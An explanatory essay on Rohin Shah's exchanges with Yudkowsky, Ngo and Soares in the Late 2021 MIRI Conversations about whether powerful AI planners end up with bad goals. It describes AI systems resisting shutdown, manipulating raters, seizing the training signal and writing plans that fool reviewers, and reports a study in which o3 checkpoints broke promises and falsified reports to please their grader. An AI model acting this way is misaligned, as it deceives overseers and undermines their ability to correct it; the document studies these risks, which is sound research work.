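# Rohin Shah's Responses to the Late 2021 MIRI Conversations

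## The debates and Shah's summary of them

The Late 2021 MIRI Conversations are a series of written debates about how dangerous advanced artificial intelligence will be and how hard it will be to make it safe. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the risks of AI, hosted them in private channels on the chat platform Discord between September and November 2021. It published the logs from November 2021 to February 2022. Most of the argument concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system able to do most intellectual work at least as well as people, and alignment, the work of getting such a system to pursue what its makers want. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at the AI company DeepMind, summarised two of the debates in his newsletter and then took part in the last debate.

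MIRI describes the transcripts as "deliberately highly unedited and raw". According to the note at the head of the first log, between Ngo and Yudkowsky, the editors fixed typos, added paragraph breaks and moved a few messages for clarity, but redacted nothing of substance apart from some names. The logs therefore show the participants thinking aloud, misreading one another and going to bed in the middle of an argument, so a sentence from a log carries less weight than it would in an essay.

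Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at MIRI, was the pessimist. By autumn 2021 he saw almost no progress on alignment and had no promising ideas of his own for changing that. Richard Ngo questioned him first and at greatest length. Judging by the affiliations on the series page, *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations*, Ngo worked at OpenAI by the time the logs came out. Paul Christiano, of the Alignment Research Center, debated Yudkowsky on takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Christiano expected a gradual takeoff and Yudkowsky a sudden one. Nate Soares of MIRI moderated the talks between Ngo and Yudkowsky and often joined in.

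Shah started the *Alignment Newsletter* in 2018 as a PhD student at Berkeley, and it had more than 2,600 subscribers by May 2022, according to EA Forum's *Alignment Newsletter* entry. In a typical item, Shah or a contributor summarises somebody else's work as neutrally as possible, and Shah then gives his own view under the heading "Rohin's opinion". In his *alignment newsletter one year retrospective* (2019) he called the opinions "probably the key feature", because a researcher who did not do the work can help readers judge how much it matters. He also mentioned there that he generally opposed the approach to AI safety he associated with Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, so regular readers knew roughly where he stood. In the public question session *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations* (March 2022), Shah said that in the newsletter he more often tries to represent the whole discourse,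 but that the opinion sections are "still entirely my beliefs". The argument for doom in his summary is therefore Yudkowsky's case in Shah's words, and Shah makes his own case only in the opinion.

The exchange with Yudkowsky grew out of that summary. On 6 November 2021 Shah emailed a draft, including his opinion, to Yudkowsky and Ngo and asked them to check that he was not misrepresenting them. Both sent objections the same day. Yudkowsky and Shah then began a chat that started from the draft's closing paragraph, and they continued it on 7 and 13 November, mostly arguing about why a powerful AI system would end up with a bad goal. Shah answered the emailed objections on 8 November. The revised text came out in January 2022 as issue 171, which the Alignment Newsletter Podcast also recorded as *Alignment Newsletter #171* (2022). On 28 February MIRI released the emails and chats together as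 *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures*, the final log of the series. MIRI also invited readers to put questions to the participants on the forum LessWrong, with 2 March as the main day for answers.

### Yudkowsky's argument in four steps

The first step is a forecast that developers will very likely keep improving AI until they reach AGI, at which point either the world ends or somebody uses an AI system to carry out a pivotal act before a careless actor can end it. "Pivotal act" is Yudkowsky's term for an action large enough to stop anyone else from destroying the world with AI. He explained the need for one in his first chat with Ngo, on 5 September. Even if many social difficulties resolve themselves, he expected that only a few actors would have AGI for between three months and two years. Somebody would have to carry out the act during that period, because afterwards too many people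 would be able to destroy the world. His stock example was to build self-replicating nanosystems that melt every GPU, the type of chip on which AI runs. He chose it to show how much power a pivotal act requires and did not propose actually doing it.

The second step is that an AI system would need to produce plans that change the world on a very large scale, whether to destroy the world or to save it, and Yudkowsky held that such plans come from what he calls consequentialism. He uses the word for planning by forecasting what will happen, anticipating obstacles and searching for ways round them, not for the ethical theory of that name. MIRI describes it as a process that "searches paths through time and selects high-scoring ones for output". On this argument, a plan made without such reasoning fails the first time something unexpected happens. Consequentialist reasoning is also supposed to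 be the simplest way to get high-impact plans, and so the one developers will find first. Yudkowsky saw the deep learning of the day as a long list of shallow heuristics, rules of thumb that each fit a narrow range of cases, which would probably not be enough to produce such plans. The planning need not be conscious or explicit. In their second chat, on 14 September, Yudkowsky complained to Ngo that people recognise consequentialism only where somebody is spelling out consequences in words, whereas he saw it in any behaviour that steers towards a destination.

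Step three concerns the source of the danger. Developers select AI systems for impressive performance, using training that repeatedly alters a system and keeps the changes that improve its results. If consequentialist reasoning is the only way to keep getting more impressive results, training will eventually produce it. But selecting for what a system can do doesn't determine what it tries to do. Survival and more power help a system achieve almost any goal (the literature calls these "convergent instrumental subgoals"), and a sufficiently capable system that pursued them without regard for people would drive humanity extinct. The conclusion is that people should expect an existential catastrophe by default.

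The fourth step is that Yudkowsky had looked at the proposed methods for avoiding this outcome and thought none of them would work.

### Ngo's replies and Yudkowsky's answers

Shah credits Ngo with five replies. Ngo first proposed that people might save the world with AI systems that lack the intelligence and agency to destroy it, where agency means roughly a disposition to act in pursuit of goals. The example was AI that does better alignment research, which Ngo had suggested as a candidate for the pivotal act in the first fifteen minutes of the September chat. Such systems do not seem to need long-term plans about the real world, so they could plausibly be safe. Yudkowsky answered that any AI system good enough at alignment research to make a real difference is almost certainly dangerous already.

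Ngo also suggested a general AI system that states a plan for reaching a goal people specify, but does not carry the plan out. Yudkowsky replied that the plan is the risky part. A misaligned system, meaning one that pursues something other than what its makers wanted, would optimise its plan for the wrong goal. If people could not understand the plan well enough to notice, they would cause the catastrophe themselves by following it.

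Two further replies concern the design of the planner. Developers might constrain a consequentialist system's reasoning to lower the risk, or they might build a system that mainly aims to produce plans with certain properties beyond their outcomes. Examples of these properties are deference to a human user and corrigibility, the disposition of an AI system to accept correction or shutdown even when its makers built it wrongly. Yudkowsky granted that such minds are possible but thought them hard to build, because the added features tend to weaken the consequentialist reasoning. He expected the first AGI to lack these features.

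During the September debate, Soares had illustrated the difficulty of corrigibility by comparing a plan to a laser beam that has to reach a small, distant target. A good plan includes ways to refocus the beam if there is fog and redirect it if there are mirrors. People who shut the AI down are like the fog, and people who adjust its aims are like the mirrors. Corrigibility requires a plan that overcomes every other kind of interference but yields to shutdown and adjustment by people.

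Ngo's last point was that he was more hopeful than Yudkowsky that people would coordinate not to use the riskiest systems. Shah noted that the debate hardly touched on this, and recorded no answer. In a comment of 12 November, printed at the end of Shah and Yudkowsky's log, Ngo estimated that the debate had moved him about 15% of the way towards Yudkowsky's position, mostly because of Yudkowsky's arguments about how hard coordination would be.

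### From draft to print

Several phrases in the published summary resulted from objections raised in the November emails. These objections show where Yudkowsky and Ngo thought a careful reader was likely to misunderstand.

Shah's draft introduced the four steps as Yudkowsky's "main argument". Yudkowsky asked people to stop using that description unless he had used it himself. He wrote that he had tailored these answers to Ngo's questions and would have emphasized different points in response to different questions. Shah asked whether this was one of several independent arguments for doom, so that refuting it would change almost nothing, or the core of Yudkowsky's view with some emphases specific to Ngo. He said he would use a narrower phrase if Yudkowsky could not say, and the published version calls the steps Yudkowsky's argument "in this dialogue". The change matters because someone who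 refutes all four steps has refuted only what Yudkowsky told Ngo in September 2021, and Yudkowsky may well have other reasons for his pessimism.

The draft's third step ended by predicting an existential catastrophe unless people find some way "to constrain the goals" that an AI system's plans serve. Yudkowsky objected that he did not divide the problem this way, and that he does not go around "randomly slicing away huge sections of the solution space". The draft made controlling goals sound like the only solution. Yudkowsky suggested saying instead that catastrophe would happen "by default", which leaves open what the remedy might be. Shah asked whether he should also change the preceding sentence, which said that selection fails to constrain goals, since something like it seemed crucial to the argument. That sentence was published unchanged.

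Ngo objected mainly to the term "narrow AI". He had in mind every system short of "literally world-destroying intelligence+agency", including some he would not call narrow, such as an oracle, a general AI that only answers questions. He pointed out that individual humans are general intelligences too but cannot destroy the world. Shah adopted Ngo's description for the published summary. He also cut the claim that narrow systems could save the world but not destroy it, because people would carry out only the good plans. Ngo thought plenty of people would be willing to use narrow AI for things that could destroy the world.

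Shah's revisions made Yudkowsky's answers in the summary harsher. In Shah's draft, Yudkowsky considered it "plausible, but" unlikely that narrow AI could do useful alignment research. Yudkowsky replied that it was "just not plausible". He argued that the danger comes from how powerful the work is, regardless of how the system does it, and that asking for safely weak systems that perform world-saving tasks is asking for "nonwet water". Shah answered that he had taken the word "plausible" from Yudkowsky, who had ranked the idea among the more plausible miracles one could name in advance, but he rewrote the answer. He also dropped a remark that AI that only states plans "might be an improvement, but not a big one". Yudkowsky saw no significant improvement if the plans were strong enough for humans to save the world with them.

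Shah's own opinion in issue 171 matches the draft of 6 November, except that "narrow AI" became "non-scary AI", which is close to an expression Soares had used in September. Shah therefore wrote the published opinion before his chats with Yudkowsky, and their hours of argument had no visible effect on it.

### Shah's agreement and his three disagreements

Shah opens his opinion with what he calls his "violent agreement". He accepts that consequentialist reasoning is a major source of the danger, that high-impact plans require it, and that people will end up building AI systems that produce such plans. He goes further than Ngo, who had doubted how much people could use the notion of consequentialism to predict about AI capable of a pivotal act.

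Shah was nonetheless "optimistic about AI safety relative to Eliezer", which is a comparison with a very gloomy man, and he suspected that the difference came down to three disagreements:

1. Many approaches "don't solve the problem" but do raise the level of intelligence an AI system needs before the problem leads to extinction. Shah cites the first four of Ngo's replies as examples. He finds it "non-trivially probable" that such approaches will prevent extinction up to the level at which people can execute a pivotal act.

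2. Consequentialist reasoning is frightening only to the extent that it is "'aimed' at a bad goal". Shah finds it non-trivially probable, again, that it will be aimed at a goal good enough to avoid existential catastrophe, without much effort on alignment.

3. "I do expect some coordination to not do the most risky things."

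## Whether a powerful planner would have a bad goal

Yudkowsky's argument needs a powerful AI system to plan well, to be capable of causing a catastrophe, and to have a goal that leads to one. Shah granted the first two. In the chat of 13 November, he accepted that any system able to carry out a pivotal act will know a great deal about the world and have abilities that carry over to new situations. He also accepted that it could use them to cause an existential catastrophe, at least where no rival system can match it. He wanted to know why such a system would have a bad goal, and none of his arguments relied on making it incapable of harm.

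Shah makes only the modest claim that a good enough goal is "non-trivially probable" even without much alignment effort. He gave no figure in the issue that the Alignment Newsletter Podcast recorded, and in the chats he repeatedly said that he did not think the systems under discussion were safe, only that they were not "overwhelmingly likely to be unsafe". To refute him, Yudkowsky therefore has to show that a bad goal is close to certain, as Yudkowsky believed, rather than just likely.

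### A game-playing system trained on ratings

Shah asked for a concrete story of how developers would end up with a misaligned system. Yudkowsky offered MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned to play Go, chess and video games without being given the rules, and asked him to suppose that "something a lot like this scaled". In the Shah and Yudkowsky log, they work out how the scaled-up system would be trained. It first plays video games, predicts text and images, solves randomly generated puzzles, and uses robots and webcams for physical tasks that are easy to score. Its developers then show it a tweet, email or other message that a user might have seen and have it write a reply, which the user rates. Nothing in this training resembles building nanosystems. Both assumed that at this stage the system is too weak to do damage through its replies or to fool its raters.

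Yudkowsky predicted, "I expect the optimization to generalize and the corrigibility to fail". Soares gave the fullest argument for this. He said that habits of thought that bring success across many domains are implicit in the problems the system faces, so training continually reinforces them. Human values, he argued, are not implicit in those problems and have no simple boundary, and training shapes them much less directly. Shah replied that a lot of human values are implicit in predicting text from the internet, and that training on human feedback is not so far removed from values.

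Shah thought it was unclear whether the outcome would be safe. He would not be hugely shocked if what people want were "natural" enough for the system to learn it from the harmless tasks alone. He pointed out that new situations do not guarantee failure, since nobody would accept that a robot trained to drive only blue cars must be bad at driving red ones. Yudkowsky agreed that novelty alone does not imply failure, because humans evolved on the savannah and now work in space.

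In Yudkowsky's story the system visibly tries to manipulate people, and Shah wanted to know what had given it a reason to. When they returned to the example on 13 November, Yudkowsky said that a system like MuZero is dangerous by nature. He said it would remove people for the same reason it stomps a Goomba, a walking enemy in *Super Mario Bros.*, because they are in the way of its goal. Shah agreed, provided the goal was a bad one, and asked which bad goal this training would produce. Yudkowsky guessed that it would be something that had roughly coincided with high ratings during training. He thought nobody could predict the details, just as nobody could have predicted what humans would be like from knowing that natural selection favours reproductive success.

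Shah accepted that the lack of a concrete story makes no one safe. But he had a hopeful possibility to set against it. An AGI would already understand human concepts from its earlier training, so "is it really so shocking" if the ratings hooked those concepts up in the right way? (He excluded GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, because he thought it lacked the concepts.)

The example gives Yudkowsky good reason to trust the system's planning more than its goals, but it doesn't justify near-certainty that the goals will fail. Shah attributed Yudkowsky's extra confidence to a "Murphy bias", the assumption that whatever nobody has proved safe will go as badly as possible, though he called this version of his explanation uncharitable. Yudkowsky replied that rockets explode unless engineers constrain every part of the design, because the strains are large compared with what the materials can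 bear, and a designer's mistakes are seldom pleasant surprises. The comparison is apt if a good goal is a precise thing that many small errors can ruin, which Shah doubted.

### Coherence

Shah then said that his optimism came more from doubting that AGI must be "very coherent" in a way that would stop corrigibility from working, and not really from the ready-made concepts. He offered to discuss this doubt, but nobody took him up on it, and the conversation moved on to a proposal for training AI systems by debate. The doubt goes back to an argument he made in 2018.

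In this literature, a coherent agent is one whose choices do not work against each other. Soares gave the example of an incoherent agent that treats an apple as worth two oranges in one trade and one orange in another, which a trader could exploit indefinitely. Coherence theorems show that an agent whose choices meet certain consistency conditions behaves as if it maximised expected utility. That is, it acts as if it gave every outcome a number, weighted each number by the outcome's probability, and took the action with the highest total. Some people concluded from the theorems that a sufficiently capable AI system must be goal-directed, and probably dangerous.

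*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* reduces Shah's reply to two premises: any behaviour maximises some utility function, and not all behaviour is goal-directed. It follows that maximising a utility function does not make a system goal-directed. The first premise has a short proof, which AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* credits to Shah. Whatever an agent did, there is a utility function that ranks that exact history above all others. For example, a robot that twitches forever maximises a utility function that ranks twitching highest.

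The logic is sound, but its conclusion is narrow. Shah thought people would probably build goal-directed systems anyway; he denied only that a theorem shows this. Grace (2021) replied in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* that the arguments still imply pressure in that direction. In November 2021, Yudkowsky's claim was about the kind of thinking that training instills in a system because it works everywhere. The twitching robot doesn't answer that claim, since no developer would keep one. Soares had also warned Shah that he would protest if Shah read "coherence" narrowly and then refuted the narrow reading.

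Shah's remaining doubt is that a system might be coherent enough to be useful but not so coherent that it resists correction. As evidence against this, MIRI cited its own search for a version of expected-utility maximisation that would let people shut an AI system down without giving the system a motive to cause or prevent the shutdown. Soares said the researchers had hoped to show that the tension between corrigibility and coherence was superficial, and added, "We failed." This is decent evidence that such a design is hard to write down, but weaker evidence about whether training might produce one by chance.

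### An agent that has to find out what people want

Shah had tried on 6 November to show by example that good behaviour and expected-utility maximisation can go together. His example was cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), in which a person and an AI agent share a goal but only the person knows what it is. The agent starts with a probability for each thing the person might want, its "reward", and a model of how people behave given what they want. Everything the person does then shifts the probabilities by Bayes' rule:

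P(reward | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | reward) × P(reward)

The agent picks the action with the highest expected reward given its current probabilities, and this makes it cautious. Suppose an agent thinks it 60% likely that its user wants a wood cleared. Clearing it is worth 1 if the user wants that and −10 if not, and leaving it alone is worth 0. Clearing the wood at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 10 = −3.4. If asking first reduces the reward by 0.1, then asking and clearing only on a yes has an expected value of 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. According to Shah, such an agent asks the most useful questions, takes care over irreversible actions while it is unsure, and in the meantime does things that are good on any likely view of what the person wants.

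Yudkowsky objected that the agent stops accepting correction once it is confident about what people want. Shah had already acknowledged this but saw no harm in it, because by then the agent would have learned what people want. But it learns that only if its starting assumptions are right, and Yudkowsky said nobody knows of any that would lead an agent to humanity's true wishes. With the wrong assumptions, a weak agent would still grab the hand of someone about to fall off a cliff, since saving a life scores well among its options, but a strong agent has other options, and those it ranks highest need not include anything people value. With the right assumptions, the agent would do good without needing to be corrigible.

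Ngo doubted that CIRL was specifically about goodness. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game *StarCraft*, also sends out scouts when it is unsure and plays safe until it knows more, and one could describe it as learning about "winningness". Shah agreed that uncertainty about anything one cares about leads to these behaviours. He was claiming only that an expected utility maximiser can show them, and so that powerful planning does not by its nature rule out "learn what is good to do" as a target. Yudkowsky, who had written down much the same idea in 2001, said he had never thought it did.

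Part of the trouble was that Shah and Yudkowsky used the word "corrigibility" differently. Shah's old research group at Berkeley had treated MIRI's and Christiano's uses of it as separate concepts, but Shah, typing late at night, didn't distinguish them. He meant a way of specifying how an AI system should find out what to pursue, instead of specifying the outcomes themselves. Yudkowsky had chosen the word to mean a safeguard against mistakes in building the system. When Shah showed him Christiano's essay on the subject, Yudkowsky thought Christiano meant roughly the same thing as he did.

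By the next morning Shah had decided that everyone had the same behaviours in mind but wanted them for different purposes. Yudkowsky wanted to survive mistakes, while others perhaps wanted an AI system to home in on the right goal. Shah conceded that CIRL does not help anyone survive mistakes and that a CIRL agent would not let people shut it down. He also admitted he had been wrong to think that Yudkowsky saw learning what people want as incompatible with expected utility. Soares was still not confident that they had understood each other.

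The exchange narrowed the dispute, with both sides now placing the difficulty in what Shah called target loading, or getting a system to care about the goal its makers chose. Shah asked whether he or Soares, if made much more intelligent, could write a plan for helping an alien civilisation that left the aliens able to correct it. Soares said he would be able to but would not be motivated to. Shah inferred that the danger requires a badly motivated planner. Soares did not dispute this, and said that "aiming the powerful optimizer is the hard bit". He also said that a system that only produced plans for reaching a given goal corrigibly would mostly solve the problem.

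### The charge of circularity

On 13 November Yudkowsky argued that a system able to predict human writing about science must somehow do science internally, and that doing science involves setting goals and working back from them. Shah asked why human scientists don't then take over the world in order to do the best possible science. One of Yudkowsky's answers was that they are not smart enough. But Shah pointed out that a scientist's goal of predicting some phenomenon serves other goals, and that Yudkowsky had not said what goals the AI system's prediction would serve.

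From this came his main complaint. Whenever he asked why the goal would be bad, he got a description of how a capable system with a bad goal would behave, and he called that "a circular argument". He did not think the conclusion lacked better support, and he listed four arguments for it, without endorsing any:

1. Only a tiny fraction of possible goals are aligned.
2. The feedback people give is unlikely to express the right goal, and even small errors are fatal.
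3. Many bad goals fit good feedback, because a system might behave well until it is able to take over.
4. Humans, the one example of strategically aware intelligence, do not pursue what the process that created them selected for.

Yudkowsky had run out of energy by then, but he disliked ending on an unanswered question and later wrote a two-part reply. In one part, he uses evolution to argue that training on a precise objective yields a system that pursues things that happened to correlate with that objective during training. Once the system is powerful enough to act far outside the training conditions, its abilities carry over better than that correlation does. Natural selection favoured reproductive success, but humans built Moon rockets "without seeming to care very much" about maximising it.

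The other part is that human raters make systematic errors. Developers cannot show an AI system what they want, only what people say when asked to judge examples, and those judgements are biased in predictable ways. People weigh losses differently from gains, for instance. Even a system that pursued its training objective perfectly would therefore be fatal, because it would learn exactly what produces the ratings, including the errors, and would correctly conclude that it can raise its score by manipulating the raters or seizing control of the training signal.

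This does answer the charge, since neither part assumes a bad goal at the outset. An exact copy of the raters' judgement includes their mistakes by definition, but the fatal conclusion also requires that the system pursue the ratings themselves, hard enough for manipulation to be worthwhile, and that its overseers fail to catch it. Earlier that day, Shah had asked why a person assisted by an AI system could not be a smarter supervisor than the system they supervise.

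The two parts also leave open the possibility that training seldom installs the exact objective but misses in a helpful direction. For example, a system could learn to give honest replies even though the ratings strictly favour replies that the rater believes are honest. While the system is too weak to fool anyone, both goals fit the data about equally well. Yudkowsky had considered this hope long before and had found no way to realise it that looked reliable, but Shah needed only a non-trivial chance, which an unreliable method can provide. The stronger worry is that rating errors, when they do appear in training, consistently favour dishonesty. Each time a rater rewards a convincing falsehood, a system that models the rater scores better than an honest one. The log ends without a reply from Shah.

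### Arguing from selection or from mechanism

Shah suspected that this disagreement came from a difference in method. He tended to ask what properties training selects for, while Yudkowsky asked what internal machinery could produce the behaviour. Yudkowsky compared optimists to alchemists who hope to give one metal the shine of gold, the hardness of steel and flesh's ability to heal, because they don't know what produces each property. He said that any consistent account of mechanisms gives a gloomier forecast than "freely combining surface desiderata". Shah agreed that mechanisms would be the better guide with perfect knowledge, but asked which kind of argument to trust given how little anyone knows.

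Shah returned to this in March 2022, in the *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations* question session. He wrote that someone who freely combined the most optimistic properties would put the chance of doom at about zero. His own estimate was far higher, so he thought the remark hardly applied to him. Another participant disagreed, arguing that reasoning from selection leaves some details unfixed, and that a single such free parameter could let someone believe in a 5% chance of doom when the true chance is 100%. Shah replied that free parameters produce errors in a predictable direction only if the person using them is biased, and he did not think he was.

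Someone who cannot work out how two properties interact may treat them as independent and multiply their probabilities. This can make the combination seem too likely. Half of all whole numbers are even and half are odd, so multiplying suggests that a quarter are both, when none are. Shah answered with a case where multiplying gives too low a figure. Half of whole numbers are even and a quarter are divisible by four, which gives an eighth for both, when the true share is a quarter. He also gave an example from AI. People had thought that playing the video game *Dota 2* well would take hierarchical planning, teamwork, an understanding of causality and more, and that one algorithm was unlikely to manage all of it, but a fairly standard method was enough for OpenAI's system. The other participant cited plans for cultured meat that implicitly require bioreactors to be both much bigger and much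 smaller. Shah conceded that his method would be too optimistic wherever properties conflict and he didn't know it.

Free parameters alone do not favour either side. Shah's approach overstates the chance of a good outcome if, as Yudkowsky held, the thinking that makes a system a good planner also makes it resist correction. It understates that chance if the knowledge that makes a system a good planner also makes human wishes easy to learn.

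### A measurement from a real training run

In November, Yudkowsky had hoped, without expecting much, that experiments might show what a system learns from feedback instead of what people meant. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, ran such an experiment on versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in one run of reinforcement learning (training by reward), before any safety training. They tested whether the model did what its developers intended or what it expected its grader, the automated process that scores its work, to reward. The behaviour looks identical in both cases when the grader rewards what the developers intended.

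The researchers therefore made the grader and OpenAI's leadership disagree. They trained two copies of the same version on invented documents such as memos, news articles and academic papers. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs and the leadership insists on honesty. The other copy's documents swap these preferences. The difference in behaviour between the copies shows how far the model follows the grader's preferences. The researchers used documents because a model might disbelieve a prompt stating the grader's wishes or recognise it as a test.

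In the main test a supervisor has the model promise not to use a file-editing tool that it needs for a coding task. The full paper, by Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, gives these rates of promise-breaking:

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
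| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

A second test, on falsifying reports to regulators, showed the same pattern. The grader's influence also grew on average in trivial choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks, while the relative influence of other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed comparatively little. The evidence that the grader's influence grew comes from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks. The extra training on documents may also have changed the models in ways nobody checked.

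The result supports Yudkowsky's point about raters, since the model came to aim at satisfying the scoring process itself. It bears less on his evolutionary argument, because the late version followed something very close to the training objective rather than a by-product of it. However, Højmark and colleagues cannot rule out that the model pleased its grader to protect some other goal. The behavior was also a broken promise in a coding test, which is far less serious than a plan to take over the world.

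The finding is awkward for Shah because a model without safety training is about the closest available example of his case of little alignment effort. In one transcript, hand-picked by the researchers, the late version recalls that OpenAI's leadership treats any deception as a failure, then makes a promise it intends to break because the task's tests would otherwise fail. It acted against what it knew its developers wanted. But Shah's standard was only a goal good enough to avoid an existential catastrophe, which is lower than keeping promises. A system that pursues a high score might meet that standard as long as the scoring is sound and the system expects to be scored.

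The experiment is also relevant to the disagreement over method. Højmark and colleagues expected the trend because tracking the grader earns a high score under almost any reward. Shah prefers this kind of argument, which reasons from what training selects for, and in this case it led to a pessimistic prediction that proved correct.

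## Whether limited AI could do the decisive work safely

Even if a powerful planner would have a bad goal, people might be able to end the danger with AI systems too weak to kill everyone. This hope underlies Shah's first disagreement with Yudkowsky. Shah thinks partial measures, such as checking a system's plans, may keep failure survivable up to the level of intelligence that a pivotal act requires.

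### Two thresholds

Neither man put it in these terms, but two thresholds make the claim exact. The fatal level is the lowest intelligence at which a misaligned system would cause extinction. The decisive level is the lowest intelligence at which a system would enable people to carry out a pivotal act. Limited AI offers a safe way through only if the decisive level is below the fatal level. With invented figures on a scale of 0 to 100, four cases might look like this:

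| Precautions | Fatal level | Decisive level | Safe range |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 60 | None |
| People check every plan | 50 | 60 | None |
| Checks, plus limits on reasoning that cost nothing | 65 | 60 | 60 to 65 |
| Checks, plus limits on reasoning that make the system less useful | 65 | 75 | None |

A precaution that makes a system less useful raises both levels, so it may not create a gap between them. Shah claimed only that there is a fair chance the gap exists.

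Yudkowsky's "nonwet water" reply means, in these terms, that any system with decisive ability already has fatal ability. He had considered plenty of partial measures himself. In the Shah and Yudkowsky log he lists several:

- penalising a system in training for having large effects on the world
- programming its search for plans to stop short of full effort
- training it to follow many simple, safe instructions, in the hope that this carries over to dangerous work
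- flagging internal activity outside the range that occurred in training

He said he could produce such ideas in great quantity, and called them a "distraction from the level of miracle we would actually need".

His argument is persuasive for nanosystems, because anyone who can design machines that build almost anything can probably design machines that kill. But it treats intelligence as a single quantity, as the table does, whereas a system might know a great deal about one subject and almost nothing about people. In the *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations* question session of March 2022, Donald Hobson proposed a network trained only to predict how particles behave. Engineers would drag atoms around on a screen, and simple optimisation would improve a motor or shrink a logic gate. Vojta Kovarik replied that blueprints for tiny machines already exist and that the hard part is assembling them.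 Another commenter asked how nanotechnology would save anyone, given that it would also speed up computer hardware. Hobson did not show that his network, which might well be safe, could do the decisive work.

The decisive level also depends on which act people have in mind. Shah's usual story implies that it is the level of intelligence needed for good alignment research. As he told it in March, researchers would find a way of aligning AI systems that took few resources compared with making them more capable. Developers would all use it, and regulation would deal with any who didn't. He expected Yudkowsky to agree that this counted as a pivotal act but to call the method magical. Steven Byrnes pointed out that the story also assumes many aligned systems could defend the world against one misaligned system from a secret military laboratory. Shah agreed that this mattered, but thought the difficulty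 of aligning very capable systems mattered more.

### Plans that people read before acting

Shah's test case in issue 171 of the Alignment Newsletter is a system that states plans without executing them. He writes that such a plan could cause extinction only if it were complicated enough that the people executing it didn't realise what it would lead to. People could therefore safely consult a system too weak to write a plan that complicated, even if the system had a bad goal.

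Yudkowsky thought that plans powerful enough to save the world would be far too complicated to check. His example was building nanomachinery, which takes megabytes of instructions to small manipulators that lay trillions of atoms in place. Nobody could work out what all those instructions were for. He granted that plans would be safe if they were too weak to have a very large effect in human hands, but an AI that produced only such plans would be "strategically isomorphic to a rock", meaning no more useful than a rock. Soares thought that having an AI propose plans without carrying them out improved safety, but "very little".

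Shah later realised that he had misread Yudkowsky on this. In a message after the 7 November chat, he explained that he had taken "the plan itself is dangerous" to mean that any plan for building nanosystems is dangerous, whoever wrote it. That had seemed obviously false to him if the planner was well-motivated. He now understood Yudkowsky to mean that reading the plan adds no safety, because a superintelligence would choose one that convinces its readers and still serves its own goals.

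The correction weakens Shah's example but doesn't refute it. Reviewers of an honest planner's work only have to catch mistakes, while a hostile planner chooses its plan partly to get past them, so checking raises the fatal level by less than the newsletter suggests. But Yudkowsky's point, as Shah restated it, is about a superintelligence, and a weaker system may not be able to predict what its reviewers will miss. People could also refuse to carry out any plan they don't fully understand, though it is much less clear that a plan simple enough for them to understand could ever be a pivotal act.

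### Help with alignment research

Shah wished that Ngo and Yudkowsky had spent more time on whether "non-scary AI" could do better alignment research. He called this a major crux and said his intuition about it drives his first disagreement. He expected the heuristics in AI systems to gradually get "less and less shallow" until the systems produce the plans that Yudkowsky calls consequentialist. He thought Yudkowsky expected "a sharper qualitative change" between lots of heuristics and whatever does the real planning. Yudkowsky's takeoff debate with Christiano involves a similar contrast.

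If the heuristics deepen gradually, there should be a period when AI systems understand enough to help with alignment but cannot yet out-plan humanity. That would make Shah's hope possible, though those systems would still have to help enough. If the change is sharp, AI systems are likely to become capable of useful research and dangerous planning at about the same time.

Yudkowsky opened the 6 November chat by demanding an example of a safely narrow AI helping with alignment research. His general theory was that optimists stay optimistic by never writing down what their AI does. When asked how powerful it is, they can picture it supplying recipes for protein factories that build nanotechnology, and when asked how safe it is, they can picture it giving a mathematician a hint, without anyone noticing that these are different systems.

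Shah did not accept this as a description of himself, and said that stories of doom seemed just as short on detail to him. He nevertheless gave three examples:

1. An AI assistant inspects a neural network, runs experiments on it and gives its parts names that people can understand. A name might be a phrase, a picture or, for a concept new to science, a paragraph. People could then work out much more easily how the parts combine.
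2. An assistant also works out those combinations itself and rewrites the network as readable code in the programming language Python.
3. An assistant searches for inputs that would make another AI system do something people would rate as bad. Developers then train the system on those inputs, or keep them as a test of other safety methods.

All three require an assistant with extensive knowledge of how a network's internal activity relates to human concepts. Shah thought developers could plausibly build one without making it very general or very consequentialist.

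Yudkowsky replied that "AIs helping us with alignment" can mean three things. Very intelligent systems could give people a textbook from the future on how to build a safe superintelligence. That would be decisive, but the systems would kill them. AI could also help with literature reviews, which is safe but far too weak. If that were enough to save the world, he said, people should already be paying humans at least $50 million to do it. Or researchers could use clever training methods to get supposed translations of a network's numbers into ordinary language. He said this had always been the plan, and he did not expect it to be enough.

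Shah said that he meant the clever training methods. Yudkowsky had a list of such ideas and guessed that about 5%, or three out of sixty, would work. He objected that better tools for looking inside AI systems would only provide "stronger evidence that our systems are planning to kill us", with no way to make them stop. Shah pointed out that searching for bad inputs does give developers something to change. But training on the failures an assistant finds is reassuring only if the training also fixes the failures the assistant misses.

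By then Shah had concluded that AI help with research was "not in fact the crux of disagreement", and the next morning he attributed the disagreement to how hard alignment is. Soares was more hesitant and suspected that Shah had not yet understood which problems worried Yudkowsky. The published newsletter still calls AI help with research a major crux. Shah's November explanation is more convincing, because he and Yudkowsky had much the same tools in mind and disagreed about how much of the problem would remain once people had them. If that explanation is right, the first disagreement depends heavily on the second, about whether a planner would have a bad goal.

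### One future or a range of futures

The complaint about abstraction came up again in a different form in March 2022, when a commenter called Vaniver said that Yudkowsky seemed to speak from his "mainline", a single worked-out picture of how the future goes, while others often said things that were just "not absurd". Shah answered, in the *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations* session, that he keeps a probability distribution over many futures. When he says that something may happen, he means that he gives a non-trivial probability to futures in which it does. Reasoning from one future looked to him like keeping a single hypothesis and dropping the rest, which he thought was so obviously bad that he suspected he had misunderstood.

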